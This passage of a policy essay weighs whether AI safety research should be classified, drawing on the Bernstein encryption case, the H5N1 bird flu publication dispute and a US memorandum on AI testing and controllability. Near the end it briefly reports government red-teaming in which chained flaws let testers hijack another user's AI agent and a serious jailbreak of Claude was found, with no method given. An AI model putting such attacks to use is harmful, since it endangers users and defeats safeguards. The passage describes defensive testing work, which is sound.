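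The government would struggle to make such a review compulsory. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption software. A federal district court agreed that the rule restrained his speech before he could publish. Mark and Scher note that the case does not bind other courts, but they expect judges to treat a ban on publishing academic AI research with similar suspicion. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A detailed recipe for a pathogen might meet that test, but a method for training honest models almost certainly would not.

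### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds.

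The board's compromise required a way to give the full papers to scientists with a good reason to read them. The government had no such system, and laws on exports and public records made it hard to create one quickly. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board voted to support publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June.

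No one is known to have misused them since. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people have the skills to repeat the work and a rare disaster might take decades to happen. The dispute is more instructive about timing, because by the time the board objected, the research was complete, several scientists had heard the results, and nobody had built a channel for sharing them privately. Labs and agencies that want to share a dangerous finding only with trusted biologists need that channel before they make the finding.

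The flu papers are a good comparison for AI threat scenarios and biology test questions, which can contain usable recipes. They are a poor comparison for safety methods, because a paper on making models refuse dangerous requests doesn't give readers a recipe for something like a virus, which can spread whether or not a vaccine exists.

### What governments do now

The classified annex to NSPM-11 may cover safety research, but the public cannot check. The memorandum itself gives defence and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, "at appropriate classification levels". Two White House advisers then review the methods before officials publish them "where appropriate". The memorandum sets no publication date and does not explain how to decide which methods to release. General testing methods, such as how often to repeat a test or how to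 measure whether a system fails under attack, contain few secrets and would help every lab.

The same memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Researchers at AI labs work on much the same problems. But agencies must do this research "in fulfillment of mission requirements", and some of their missions involve killing people. A commander may want a system that never refuses a lawful order to strike. A technique developed for that purpose could make it harder to build a model that refuses to help with violence, which the public may want.

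Secret safety research could drift towards weapons in this way without anyone intending to mislead the public. The people who pay for the work would keep asking for what they need, and no outsider could point out that its purpose had changed. CSIS describes how close the two kinds of work already are. Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control, and the laboratories can use AI in simulations to look for faults in the stockpile. Some of this work could prevent accidents. There is no public evidence that safety research has drifted towards weapons, but there probably wouldn't be any if the research were classified.

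Testing that is confidential but largely unclassified is better documented publicly. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave both governments access to Claude at several stages of development and to a classifier that detects jailbreaks.

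With this access, the American centre helped uncover two flaws in OpenAI's systems. The company's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known technique and took over another user's AI agent in about half of their attempts. Government testers also found a jailbreak of Claude so serious that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic concluded that deeper access had led to more sophisticated findings.

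These accounts come from the labs, which chose what to reveal, and neither gives enough detail for a reader to copy the attacks. But other developers learned that a flaw that looks harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with others, and that some safeguards need redesigning rather than patching. If CAISI had classified the work, the engineers who had to repair the systems would have needed clearances to read about the flaws.
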